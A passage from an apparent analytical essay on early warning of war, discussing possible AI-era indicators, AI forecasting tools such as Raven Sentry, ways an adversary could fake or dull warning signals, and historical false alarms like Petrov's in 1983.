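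Signs involving blood, fuel and families are more persuasive than wiper malware because they show what an army expects to happen to people. Cable-repair ships are also worth watching. An attacker planning to cut cables might first bring its own repair ships home, where the enemy could not seize them, and ship trackers could notice that. But repair ships spend much of their time waiting in port anyway.

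### How the AI signs could mislead

An army that relies on AI would need extra computing power at the start of a war to search images, translate intercepts and run agents. If it rented that power from commercial companies, other customers might suddenly lose access to machines they had reserved. Such shortages would usually have causes other than war, because AI companies often move chips to train a new model or cope with a rush of users.

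Limits on access are just as ambiguous. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, not because it expected a war. Several competing companies cutting off users in one foreign country on the same day, without giving a reason, would be more striking. But they could all be responding to a new export rule, so analysts should count the cutoffs as one sign.

Hardened data centres are weak evidence of who will attack, because a state planning a war would want to protect its computers from retaliation, and so would a state that feared being attacked. Since Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, any large operator has had good reason to think about air defence.

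The closest precedent for scientists going quiet is from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. Flyorov was right, but the silence was a sign of a weapons project and didn't show when an attack would come. The disappearance of leading AI researchers from conferences would likewise be better evidence of a secret project than of a coming war. Their absence could still be dangerous, since a rival that feared the project might sabotage it.

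Staff working late is an even weaker sign. An account on the social network X that tracks customer traffic at pizza shops near the Pentagon reported a rush about an hour before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. As a warning sign, this is no better than the lit windows the KGB watched for, because there is no count of the busy evenings when nothing happened.

### AI as a warning tool

AI could ease some of the problems Grabo described. In a crisis, reports arrive faster than anyone can read them, foreign newspapers wait for translation, and analysts have to rely on memory because they have no time to search old files. Software can read and translate nearly all of this material, and compare this week with the same week in previous years.

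The US military tried this in Afghanistan with a system called Raven Sentry, which looked for signs of coming insurgent attacks in weather records, news, social media and satellite images. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, reported in 2024 that by October 2020 the system was about 70% accurate, similar to human analysts, and much faster than they were. This is encouraging, but Raven Sentry had many earlier attacks to learn from, while invasions of one state by another are so rare that a system for predicting them would have little to train on.

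Researchers who study civil conflict have run into a similar difficulty. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who forecast conflict from news articles, found that recent violence is by far the best predictor of more violence. The news helped them predict outbreaks in countries that had been peaceful, but those forecasts were much less precise.

Even a very good warning tool would give mostly false alarms. Suppose it sounds the alarm before 90% of wars and in only 5% of ordinary months. Its likelihood ratio is 18, so an alarm raises a 1% chance of war to about 15%, which means roughly 85% of its alarms would be false.

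AI would probably help less with the mistakes that mattered most in 1973 and 2022. Zeira had the reports and French analysts knew about the troops, but they misjudged what Sadat and Putin would risk. Proctor (2024) argues in *The Warning Renaissance* that warning analysts should think more about what is possible, whereas intelligence analysis traditionally concentrates on what is most likely. An AI system could easily write the strongest argument that an unlikely attack is coming every week, but officials would probably stop reading it after a few quiet months.

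### Deceiving the software

An enemy that knows which signs a warning system uses can fake them. In 2021 the researcher Bjorn Bergman reported false AIS radio tracks that showed nearly 100 warships in places they had never visited. A system that relied on these broadcasts could have reported a naval build-up that did not exist. Satellite images could have exposed the trick by showing no ships at those positions.

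AI also makes false confirmation much easier to produce. An attacker could invent one troop movement and have a language model describe it in 50 posts, each in the voice of a different local resident. Suppose the warning system treats each post as very weak evidence, with a ratio of only 1.1, but assumes that the posts are independent. It would multiply them to get

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

and raise a 1% chance of war to about 54%. If it recognised that the posts had a single origin, the estimate would stay at about 1.1%.

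An enemy can also teach a system to ignore a real threat. Egypt's repeated call-ups in 1973 did this to human analysts, and software that learns from past events could be just as vulnerable. A simple statistical rule, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, estimates the chance that the next call-up leads to war after 20 that didn't as

(0 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 4.5%

After 100 harmless call-ups, the estimate would fall below 1%. The rule works when nobody is trying to manipulate it, but an enemy can deliberately rehearse until the estimate is as low as it likes, and then attack.

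### Acting on a false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not detected any. Investigators later found that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The radars were a valuable check because sunlight on clouds could not cause the same error in them.

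Even a government with a month to assess a warning, rather than the minutes Petrov had, can make a false alarm worse, because its precautions may look like preparations to attack. Suppose that two rivals each put the chance of an attack by the other at 2%, and each thinks a partial mobilisation is ten times as likely if the other is planning to attack as if it isn't. One of them mobilises after a false alarm. The other's estimate rises to about 17%, so it mobilises too. This seems to confirm the first government's original fear, but that government should give the second mobilisation very little weight as evidence because its own mobilisation caused it.

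When several NATO members heard the American warning about Ukraine in November 2021, they feared that a strong response might provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent. The opposite danger was that Ukraine would do too little. A government can reduce both risks by choosing precautions that would help in a war but don't threaten anyone, such as testing backups, putting repair crews on call and moving aircraft away from their usual bases.

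Precautions such as relocating forces are worth taking at a 15% chance of war, even though a first strike at those odds would be a mistake about six times out of seven. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, while Zelensky was still playing down the threat, Ukraine's air force moved many of its aircraft and missile batteries. Some of Russia's first missiles hit positions they had already left.
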